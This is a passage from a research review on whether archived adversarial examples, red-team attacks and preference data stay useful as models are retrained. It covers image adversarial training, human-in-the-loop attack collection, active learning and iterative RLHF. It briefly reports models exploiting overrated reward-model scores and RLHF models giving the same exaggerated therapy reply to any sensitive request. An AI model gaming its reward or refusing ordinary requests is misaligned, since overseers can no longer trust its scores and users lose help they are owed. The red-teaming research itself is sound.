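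On ImageNet, however, training on fresh attacks did not make classifiers robust. Kannan and colleagues' version of Mądry and colleagues' training reached only 3.9% accuracy under direct attack. Against transferred attacks, which training on fixed attacks was designed to resist, it scored 36.5%, well below the ensemble-trained network's 47.1%. Kannan and colleagues' own method, which also trains the network to give similar outputs for a clean picture and its attacked version, appeared to reach 27.9% under direct attack. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) soon reduced that to 0.1%.

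### Reusing attacks from the previous epoch

Fresh iterated attacks take much more compute than fixed ones. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried a compromise in which they kept each picture's attack from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and updated it in the next.

Reusing stored attacks works only if they still work after an epoch of training. To check this, the researchers saved a network after each of the three epochs before a target epoch, made attacks on the saved versions and tested them on the network from the target epoch. They calculated the ratio between the numbers of errors the attacks caused on the later and earlier networks, and did the same for the losses. Both ratios were above 0.93 for all three epochs, on MNIST and CIFAR10, and higher than for networks trained separately from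 different random seeds.

The experiment tested transfer across at most three epochs, so it doesn't show how quickly transfer declines. Attacks soon become useless early in training, when the weights change fast, so the method discards all its stored perturbations every 10 epochs on CIFAR10 and starts again. It never needs to do this on MNIST. From this indirect evidence, how long an attack lasts seems to depend on how much the model has changed, and the number of epochs is only a rough guide to that.

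The method, ATTA, starts from the stored attack and takes one or more gradient steps against the current network, so the attack grows stronger from epoch to epoch. On CIFAR10, one step in each of 10 epochs produced attacks as strong as 12 steps taken all at once against the final network. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched 35 steps taken at once. Steps computed against slightly outdated networks were therefore nearly as effective as steps computed against the final one.

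Training normally shifts and flips each picture at random, so a stored adversarial change no longer lines up with the picture in the next epoch. ATTA reverses the shift before storing the change. Without this correction, accuracy under attack fell from 51.0% to 42.6%.

The table shows the main results on CIFAR10. The accuracies are for 20-step and 100-step attacks on the finished network.

| Starting point of each training attack | Steps per epoch | Accuracy, 20-step attack | Accuracy, 100-step attack | Training time (minutes) |
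|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 1 | 22.3% | 21.6% | 435 |
| Original picture | 10 | 47.1% | 46.8% | 2,027 |
| Last epoch's attack | 1 | 51.0% | 48.2% | 134 |
| Last epoch's attack | 10 | 54.3% | 52.6% | 690 |

One-step ATTA was about 15 times faster than ten-step training from the original pictures and slightly more robust, although its lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.4 under the longer attack. Reuse explains only part of the speed-up, because ATTA took less than a third of the time even when both methods used one step. Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA for only 40 epochs and ran the other methods with their developers' recommended settings, so its shorter schedule probably accounts for much of that difference.

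MNIST gives a cleaner comparison because the one-step runs took similar times there. With one step per attack, ATTA reached 96.3% accuracy under attack in 5 minutes, while standard training reached only 15.8%. Standard training took 40 steps per attack and 66 minutes to reach 96.2%.

Later work still reused earlier attacks but found less reason to store them. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, studied a collapse common in one-step training, in which the training attacks suddenly stop working and the network loses all its robustness. When the attacks started from random points, accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks was 0% by the end of training. Starting from the previous epoch's attacks prevented the collapse and gave 42.8% accuracy in the same 51 minutes of training.

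Starting from the previous *batch's* attacks worked almost as well, at 42.1%, even though those attacks were made for different pictures. They were much fresher than the previous epoch's attacks, which were made for the same pictures but many training steps earlier. A good starting point evidently doesn't have to come from an earlier attack on the same picture.

Their best version combined gradients from all earlier epochs and added a penalty for treating the stored and updated attacks differently. It reached 49.0% in 73 minutes, about the same as iterated training reached in 265 minutes. Much of the gain came from the penalty, which raised the result to 46.8% even with random starts. With the penalty in place, starting from the last epoch's attacks also gave 46.8%, so the last epoch alone added nothing and the longer history added about two points.

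A year later, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* that random starts also avoid the collapse if the step size is right. Three kinds of random start scored between 41.3% and 42.4%, compared with 42.8% for reuse, in the same amount of time. The researchers chose random starts for their own method because storing a change for every picture takes a lot of memory.

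### What carries over to language models

The image experiments had the advantage of a clearly defined set of attacks, because the attacker could change each pixel by at most ε. Kannan and colleagues call this "a simplified task", chosen because it is easier to benchmark, and expect real attackers to use changes that don't fit such limits. Safety training lacks this advantage because a jailbreak can be any text, including a long conversation. Nobody can list all the possible attacks or say how many of them an archive covers.

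Gradients are also much more useful for updating attacks on images than on text. One gradient step turns the last epoch's image attack into a slightly better one. A developer can compute gradients for its own language model, but words are discrete, so it can't move a sentence slightly along the gradient. Updating an old jailbreak means trying many rewrites and judging the responses. ATTA's savings therefore don't transfer to language models, though its basic idea of starting the search for a new attack from an old one might.

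ATTA's task also stays fixed, since it attacks the same pictures with the same labels in every epoch. In safety training, both the task and the right answer can change between versions. Zheng and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they made attacks against the network's own changing predictions instead of the fixed label. Accuracy under attack was 52.1%, compared with 54.5% for the fixed label.

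A transfer ratio of 0.93 between neighbouring epochs is weak evidence of how well attacks transfer between two released models, which may differ in their training data, size and purpose. Researchers have to measure transfer between language models directly.

When a red-teaming program finds fewer and fewer failures, the model may be safer, or the program's attacks may have become weaker, as happened with one-step training. Testing with attacks from other sources helps distinguish the two. This warning carries over from image classifiers better than the numbers do.

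## Human attackers working against models that are updated each round

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups of researchers studied attacks that people wrote against language models, in some cases while the model changed from round to round. This method is called data collection with a model in the loop. A worker writes an example, such as a question about a paragraph, and marks the right answer. The model answers immediately, so the worker can see what it gets wrong and try again. If the worker fools the model, other people usually check that the worker's answer is right before the example goes into the dataset.

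Some researchers paid workers more for fooling the model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, paid 75 cents for a set of five questions and another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so a worker could double the fee by fooling it with all five. Dinan and colleagues gave their workers only points, which had no effect on pay.

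These older studies used models with a few hundred million parameters at most, and nearly all the tasks had one right answer, such as deciding whether a message is offensive or finding the words in a paragraph that answer a question. A chat model writes free text, and whether a given answer is harmful depends on the developer's policy. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a public platform for this kind of data collection, left text-generation tasks to further research. *Adversarial Arena* has since applied the idea to chat models in a contest between university teams, but the attackers were bots.

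Because the old tasks are simple, though, the right answer to a question stays right however much the model changes, so the stored targets aren't subject to specification staleness or capability staleness. If old data lose their value in these studies, the cause must therefore be the attacks.

### Three rounds of offensive messages

Dinan and colleagues trained their first classifier on comments by Wikipedia editors. They collected 1,000 successful attacks in each of three rounds, and from the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each point.

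| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Messages that got past the original classifier | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Messages that got past the newest classifier | 74.3% | 31.7% | 19.1% |

The newest classifier had become harder to fool. The workers hadn't gotten worse at fooling classifiers, since they fooled the original one at least as often in round 3 as in round 1.

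The next table shows each classifier's F1 score for the offensive class on held-out attacks from each round. F1 combines the share of offensive messages the classifier catches with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. Dashes mark scores that are zero by design, because the workers kept only messages that those classifiers had missed.

| Training data added to the Wikipedia comments | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | Wikipedia comments |
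|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 83.3 |
| Round 1 | 71.8 | – | 32.1 | 81.3 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | – | 78.9 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 78.0 |
| 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 82.1 |

The last classifier scored within about two points of its predecessor on the older attacks, so it kept the earlier defences while adding a new one. This is the hoped-for result when every old round stays in the training data. The new defence came with a drop of about five points on the Wikipedia comments.

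Training on ordinary offensive messages, which workers wrote without trying to fool a model, prepared models fairly well for the first round of attacks but very poorly for the third. The attacks had moved away from plain insults. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the attacks in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. More of the later attacks relied on negation.

In the table, the classifier trained only on round 1 scored 32.1 on the round 3 attacks, all of which had fooled its successor. The older classifier therefore caught some attacks that the newer one missed. Retraining may have weakened some defences, or the two classifiers may have differed by chance. Kiela and colleagues worry that retraining can weaken defences, which they call cyclical "progress", and recommend testing every new model on all the earlier rounds, perhaps with less weight on the older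 ones.

Dinan and colleagues didn't report results for a classifier trained on round 3 alone, so we can't tell whether the data from earlier rounds helped against the newest attacks.

Attackers quickly got around a classifier trained on archived attacks by changing the format. After three rounds of single messages, workers wrote offensive replies in a conversation instead. Their average score rose from 1.6 back to 2.89, although they now faced the classifier trained on all three rounds. One worker replied to a person who loved to read by saying that menus didn't count. The reply is harmless out of context, and the single-message data could not have taught the classifier to consider earlier messages.

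Kiela and colleagues report on four rounds of hate-speech collection on Dynabench, in which trained analysts rather than crowdworkers wrote the entries. The analysts fooled the model less often as the rounds went on, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. For about half the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also wrote a slightly altered version with the opposite label. These altered versions may have kept the model from learning the attackers' habits instead of the task, so it is hard to attribute the gain to updating the model alone.

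### Twenty rounds with no model, a frozen model or an updated one

Both projects ran only three or four rounds, and neither compared an updated model with one that stayed the same. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran 20 rounds and made that comparison, and it is the cleanest test of the question. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a paragraph supports a given statement. Workers wrote statements about a small set of paragraphs under three conditions: with no model, with a model that stayed frozen, and with a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each condition produced 550 examples per round, or 11,000 in all.

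Workers fooled the frozen model at about the same rate throughout, while their success against the updated model fell. As with the offensive messages, the fall was therefore due to improvements in the model rather than worker fatigue.

In the early rounds, the ordinary data produced the best models, and the adversarial data did better only later. By the end, a model trained on the updated-model data made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than one trained on the ordinary data. The researchers think this is because each round covers only a few kinds of difficulty, so it takes many rounds to cover most of what the task requires. If so, studies that stopped after one to three rounds tested the method when it performs worst.

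The frozen condition resembles a developer who keeps attacking checkpoint 1 long after releasing checkpoint 2. The updated condition resembles a red-team archive, since by the last round only the newest 550 examples came from attacks on the latest model. The other 10,450, or 95%, came from attacks on its predecessors. The most successful dataset of the three was therefore almost entirely stale in the narrow sense. It differed from the other two in that its examples came from attacks on a long series of different models.

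The researchers also trained ALBERT, a newer model that none of the workers had faced, on each of the three datasets.

| Training data | ALBERT's accuracy | Errors compared with ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three datasets | 69.1% | |
| No model in the loop | 83.1% | |
| Frozen model in the loop | 84.6% | 9% fewer |
| Updated model in the loop | 85.8% | 16% fewer |

Data collected against a predecessor clearly helped a model from outside the loop, but 14 of the 16.7 points of improvement came from having any examples of the task at all. The updated-model data had a smaller advantage over ordinary data here, with 16% fewer errors compared with 26% in the main experiment, presumably because some of what the workers found was peculiar to the model they were attacking. Data collected against the frozen model, which had fallen far behind by the end, still produced more than half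 of the adversarial gain. Retraining the model after every round added the remaining 1.2 points, a modest improvement for the effort.

None of the data improved performance on two outside test sets: MNLI, which covers many kinds of text, and HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shortcuts such as word overlap. This isn't very surprising, since the workers wrote about only a small set of paragraphs. The 20 rounds of attacks made the model more robust on examples like those in its training data, but there was no sign that this carried over to other data.

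### Questions written to beat a weaker model

The same problem is harder for a developer that moves to a much stronger model, because its archived attacks were made against the weaker one. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked whether such data become outdated. They had workers write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs against three increasingly strong models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, a standard set of ordinary questions. The workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

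Bartolo and colleagues then trained fresh copies of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source. The scores in the table measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Ordinary questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
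| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Questions that had fooled BiDAF, by far the weakest model, were nearly as useful as questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself for training RoBERTa to handle its own failures, and they were more useful for everything else. When people wrote questions to fool a stronger model, the questions resembled ordinary ones less, and models trained on them did worse on ordinary questions.

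Fresh attacks helped slightly more than older ones once Bartolo and colleagues added the full set of about 88,000 ordinary questions to the training data. On questions that had fooled it, RoBERTa scored 26.7 with no adversarial training questions, 42.4 with those written against BiDAF, 43.7 with those written against BERT and 45.9 with those written against RoBERTa. Training on all three adversarial sets raised the score to 52.7. Part of this last gain comes from having three times as many adversarial questions, but combining old and new attacks evidently did no harm.

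The transfer probably occurred because people fooled the models with questions that are hard in general. In samples of 100 questions, the paragraph stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the ordinary questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions required more paraphrasing, outside knowledge and combining of facts, which are harder than matching words even for a stronger model. Some jailbreaks may exploit equally general weaknesses, but these results provide little evidence about jailbreaks that depend on a quirk that one round of training removes.

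The copies of RoBERTa had never trained on the BiDAF questions before, so the experiment matches the case of a developer that trains a new model from scratch and uses the old archive on it for the first time. It doesn't show what repeated training on the same attacks would do for a model that already resists them.

Bartolo and colleagues also measured how much of an attack's success is due to chance. They retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The original models had answered none of the stored test questions exactly right, but the retrained copies got 11.6% right for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. If a developer re-runs archived attacks on a new checkpoint and finds that a tenth or a fifth of them no longer work, the new safety data may not be the cause, because a model retrained on the old data might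 have shown the same drop.

The old data became less useful for testing sooner than for training. A trained RoBERTa scored 73.2 on the questions written against BiDAF, not far below the 78.5 scored by people without special expertise, so those questions left little room to measure further improvement. The newer questions left more room but were less reliable. Checkers could answer about 88% of the questions written against BiDAF and 83% of those written against RoBERTa, and Bartolo and colleagues discarded the rest from the test sets.

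Tests built from one model's failures are also biased against that model. Even after BERT and RoBERTa had both trained on all the data, each did worse than the other on the questions written against it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) state the general problem in their title, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. The same bias favoured checkpoint 2 in the earlier example of 1,000 attacks.

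### Losses on ordinary questions

The studies so far mostly tested models on attacks. *Models in the Loop* (2021) notes two criticisms of the method: the data don't necessarily improve results on ordinary tests, and they depend on which model was in the loop. The main evidence for the first is a study by Kaushik and colleagues. They randomly assigned workers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA, or without a model, so differences between the datasets come from the collection method and not from who wrote the questions.

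For each model in the loop, they built three training sets with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model. The second contained a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written while trying to fool it, including those that failed. The third contained ordinary questions. The table shows the share of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on about 11,300 questions from the BERT group or its ordinary counterpart.

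| Test set | Fooled BERT | Tried to fool BERT | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues' questions against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Bartolo and colleagues' questions against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP (also built adversarially) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, including ones that different workers had written against a different model. On most other tests, models trained on adversarial questions did worse than models trained on ordinary ones. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside test sets, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

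Training on a random selection of attempted attacks, including failures, worked about as well as training on successful attacks alone when measured on adversarial tests, and better on ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the effort to fool the model may matter more than success. Developers who keep only successful attacks, as in the earlier example of 1,000, may therefore be discarding useful training data as well as a record of what the old model resisted. Attempts that failed against checkpoint 1 are also less closely tied to its weaknesses, so they might stay useful for longer, though none of these studies tested that.

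Adding ordinary data reduces the losses. Bartolo and colleagues found no noticeable drop on ordinary questions when the training data included the full SQuAD set. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, models trained on adversarial data caught up on more of the outside tests after the researchers added 23,100 existing questions. In safety training, the closest equivalents of ordinary tests and the loss on them are harmless requests and over-refusal. The parallel is loose, but it supports mixing general tasks into every round.

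### Data that a program selects for one model

The least encouraging evidence comes from active learning, a related field that involves no attackers. A program scores a pool of unlabelled texts, picks the ones that the current model labels with the least confidence, and sends those to people for labelling. As with a red-team archive, one model's weaknesses determine what goes into the dataset. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) studied what happens when the dataset is still used after that model has been replaced.

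One study compared three kinds of text classifier on four datasets. Training on data selected by the same kind of model beat training on an equally large random sample in 60.9% of cases, but only in 37.5% of cases when a different kind of model had selected the data. For example, an LSTM, a type of neural network, reached 86.7% accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences after training on a random sample. It reached 87.6% with data it had selected itself and 85.8% with data selected by another type of network. The differences are small, but in the last case a developer would have got better accuracy with less effort by picking texts at random.

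Lowell and colleagues found that transferred data consistently beat random samples on a different task, identifying the names of people, places and organizations in text. But *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that BERT and ELECTRA, which are similar in size and ability, could not substitute for each other when selecting data for one of the same datasets.

These results seem to conflict with Bartolo and colleagues' finding that examples that fool a weak model are useful training data for a strong one. Differences in the tests explain much of the disagreement. Lowell and colleagues tested on ordinary data, where Kaushik and colleagues also found that training data aimed at a model often did worse than untargeted data. Bartolo and colleagues' large gains were on adversarial questions. The source of the examples probably matters too. A person trying to fool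 a model writes something new and difficult, whereas a selection program picks existing texts near one model's boundary between classes, and that boundary may be elsewhere for another model.

Kiela and colleagues suggest putting several models of different types in the loop, so that workers have to find weaknesses the models share. They admit that nobody can account for future models, but assume that a varied group of good current models is a reasonable approximation. A safety team applying this idea would prioritize attacks that work on several checkpoints or on other developers' models.

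The alternative is to keep collecting new attacks, which gets more expensive as models improve. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of Adversarial NLI, a three-round dataset for the same paragraph-and-statement task, at about $1.00 per example, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts.

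## Preference data from earlier models in repeated rounds of RLHF

In the experiments on image classifiers and question answering, each example had a fixed right answer. In RLHF, the reward model instead learns from people's choices between responses from whatever model the developer had at the time. When the language model changes, both the stored pairs and the reward model trained on them can go out of date.

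Developers noticed this problem as soon as they repeated RLHF, so there is a fair amount of evidence about it. Most of it concerns helpfulness, engagement or mathematical reasoning, but very little measures resistance to attack.

### How a reward model loses accuracy

A reward model usually gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which response people will prefer:

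probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training fits the scores to the stored choices, so the predictions are reliable only for responses like the stored ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get higher scores. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, the first model's responses mostly have low scores, so the reward model's training data includes few responses like the high-scoring ones that come later. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model also learns to write more answers of that kind.

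In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and used the second to check the first's scores. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. Because both were trained on the same kind of data, they probably shared some errors, which the check may have missed.

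Crowdworkers, who provided a more independent check, thought the final models had improved much less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the discrepancy came from using stored conversations. During training, the language model wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced. In the workers' tests, the models under comparison wrote every reply, so the conversations went differently. When Bai and colleagues scored the workers' own conversations instead, the predictions came considerably closer to the workers' opinions.

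The most detailed figures come from Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the language model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each new batch of preference data, Meta trained a reward model on all the data collected so far. The table shows how often each reward model picked the response that annotators preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

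| Newest data in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost about 15 points on a batch collected less than a month later, but hardly any more on the two batches after that. On a second kind of data, where annotators chatted live with the language model, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The batches may also have differed in topics and annotators, so changes in the language model may not explain the whole drop.

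The old preferences stayed valid even though they didn't prepare the reward model for new responses. The December model did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping their annotation guidelines nearly constant. A safety team that has rewritten its rules can't expect its old and new judgements to be as consistent.

Relying too heavily on a reward model can also make the product worse. Version 12 of Meta's model won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to the reward model for user conversations, but only 43.7% according to the one for internal conversations. In a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for win rates of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning sign.

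### Weekly updates at Anthropic

The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons from the current model and retrain the reward model on them. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round, crowdworkers compared responses from the latest language models, and the researchers mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones. They then trained a new reward model and a new language model. Because RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, the researchers kept several model snapshots in use at once.

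They ended up with three sets of data. The first came from a model that had not yet been through RLHF, the second from the same model with a reward model picking the best of several responses, and the third from the weekly RLHF models. The final reward model, trained on all three, was right 74% of the time on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. So new data didn't fully restore its accuracy, probably because good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones.

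Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language models trained with the weekly data to those trained without it. But the newer models were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To separate these effects, Bai and colleagues trained two more models with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first set, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sets. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on all three sets.

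This is good evidence that comparisons from a series of models are better than the same number from the first model alone. It doesn't show that developers should discard old data, because a third of the winning mixture came from the oldest set and no run used only the newest data. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their workers got better over time, which would have improved the later comparisons regardless of which model produced the responses.

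The experiment covered only helpfulness. Of the project's roughly 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, 42,000 came from the first set and none from the weekly models. At one stage, many of the RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the stored comparisons, so the models could learn little more from those comparisons.

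More red-teaming data of the same kind might not have helped. Workers had to pick the *more* harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. The data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request, especially after the first turn. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers pick the best response in future. The problem came from what the data recorded, so collecting it again from a newer model wouldn't have solved it.

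### Skills lost between versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar procedure for Meta's chat models. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in batches, using the latest chat models for each batch so that the reward models stayed accurate for them. It also trained the reward models on public datasets of other models' responses. Meta saw no harm from these datasets and kept them in the hope that they would make the reward models harder to exploit.

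Meta was at first much stricter about which responses it used to train the language model. For the early versions, it sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest model, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the next version on the results, so version 3 trained only on samples from version 2. The models kept improving overall, but Meta noticed from reading version 3's output that it was worse than its predecessors at some things, such as writing poems that rhyme. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions. It says this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

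Each version seems to have started from the same base model. If so, skills could pass from one version to the next only through the training data, and any skill missing from the latest samples would disappear. The old samples were off-policy, but they were the best answers earlier versions had given, and they covered things the newest samples didn't.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates computers, whose developers start every round of supervised training from the same checkpoint so that the model keeps earlier improvements through the data without inheriting damage from earlier training. Before each round, they check which tasks the current model still fails, and updated teacher models write new demonstrations for those tasks. For reinforcement learning, they drop tasks that the model has already mastered or can't yet do at all. In safety training, the equivalent would be to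 retest the archived attacks every round and write new target responses for those that still work.

The alternative is to continue from the previous model, which in iterative DPO usually also becomes the new reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that a model trained on noisy preferences then passes its errors to the next round, where they can grow. As the theory section showed, resetting the reference also has the drawback of restoring the full weight of old pairs that the model has already learned.

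### Old prompts with fresh responses

Developers can reuse old prompts and have the current model write new responses to them, as OpenAI does with its generated attacks. Nie and colleagues tested whether the age of the prompts still matters. They ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from users' conversations with the latest model and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement per active user than the one trained on older prompts, and scored 1.6% higher on a measure of how many users engaged.

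Each prompt included the conversation so far, so the older prompts contained replies by older models, as archived multi-turn attacks do. The result suggests that fresh responses don't fully make up for a stale conversation, but users' interests may also have changed in the meantime. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to safety, which is a very different goal from engagement.

### Whether a model's past responses can replace fresh ones

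Fresh responses take more resources to obtain than stored ones. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether a large and varied enough archive of stored responses would work as well.

They used four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena. They used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges to relabel every pair of responses. The offline method trained a language model directly on these pairs. The online method trained a reward model on the same pairs, then used it to compare fresh responses from the language model during training. Both methods used IPO, a loss related to DPO.

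A model can change more under one method than under another, so Tang and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from the starting point. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from the trained model

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model. As the divergence grew, performance with both methods rose at first and then fell. At the same divergence, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was wide for summarization and helpfulness, and narrower for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

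The most relevant test for an archive used the online run's own data. Tang and colleagues saved every pair that the run produced, with its label, and trained a new model on them offline. They shuffled the pairs first, because a new model with the same starting point would simply repeat the online run if it saw them in the original order. The new model therefore received the same responses and labels as the online one, but usually at a different point in training. On most of the datasets, it did hardly any better than a model trained on the ordinary offline data. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result.

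Coverage therefore can't explain most of the gap, at least with this loss. The timing apparently matters because a model learns more from a response it is currently likely to write. But the timing doesn't have to be exact, since a little shuffling made no difference and performance dropped only when the order became much more random. This fits the earlier finding that a model can learn mathematics about as well from responses up to 100 updates old as from fresh ones.

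Two further tests make the result less discouraging for archives:

- **A different loss:** Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the better response in each pair. Ordinary offline data still did worse than online training on most tasks, but the shuffled online data now did about as well. Old responses may thus be less of a problem when the model only imitates the good ones and doesn't also learn to avoid the bad ones.
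- **Larger models:** The main experiments used models with 770 million parameters. With 3 billion and 11 billion, the shuffled data came much closer to online training on two of three tasks, while the ordinary offline data caught up more slowly. Today's leading models are much larger still, but three sizes are too few to predict whether the gap disappears.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the stored responses were too low in quality. They generated new pairs with the finished online model, which was very good, and had the simulated judge label them. A new model trained offline on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. In offline training, the data's resemblance to the starting model's responses mattered more than its quality.

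*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar result for training across languages. When researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM with DPO on responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and sometimes got slightly worse. Training EuroLLM on its own responses worked much better.

Another possible explanation was that the reward model is better than the offline language models at telling good responses from bad. It was right about 70% to 90% of the time on its training data, while the offline models peaked at about 70% when Tang and colleagues used the models' probabilities to classify the pairs. But more accurate classification didn't go with better responses, and language models trained online wrote better responses than the offline ones despite classifying the stored pairs slightly worse than chance.

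Offline training had made both responses in the stored pairs less likely, especially the worse one. That improves classification, but the lost probability can go to responses that nobody has judged, as in the coverage theory.

The online method's reward model became less accurate as the language model moved away from the original data, which probably explains part of the eventual decline in performance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the distinction between the two methods is unclear in practice, because an offline method with regularly updated data is effectively online.

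Two papers try to get more out of existing preference pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that a separate reward model learns people's preferences more accurately than a language model trained with DPO, and transfers what the reward model has learned to the language model without collecting new responses. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a Qwen model on preference pairs that another team had gathered for a different family of models. With DPO alone, the model learned slowly, but training became more stable when the model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, which brought its outputs closer to the data. With a red-team archive, that first step would also teach the model any outdated refusals among the preferred responses.

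### When existing responses work better

A model's own responses aren't better training data for every model, although Tang and colleagues' results seem to favour them. Sun and colleagues, whose Zephyr result appears in the theory section, trained five models with two rounds of DPO. In each round they used either existing responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers, or new responses from the model being trained. The same automatic judge labelled both kinds. The table shows how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers, adjusted for length.

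| Responses used in training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Existing | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Own, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
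| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Llama-3, by far the strongest model, gained most from its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did best with existing responses followed by its own, and the order mattered a lot. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 did best with existing responses throughout. Pythia also did best with existing responses in each single round, but its scores and Phi-2's were so low that differences of a point or so don't mean much.

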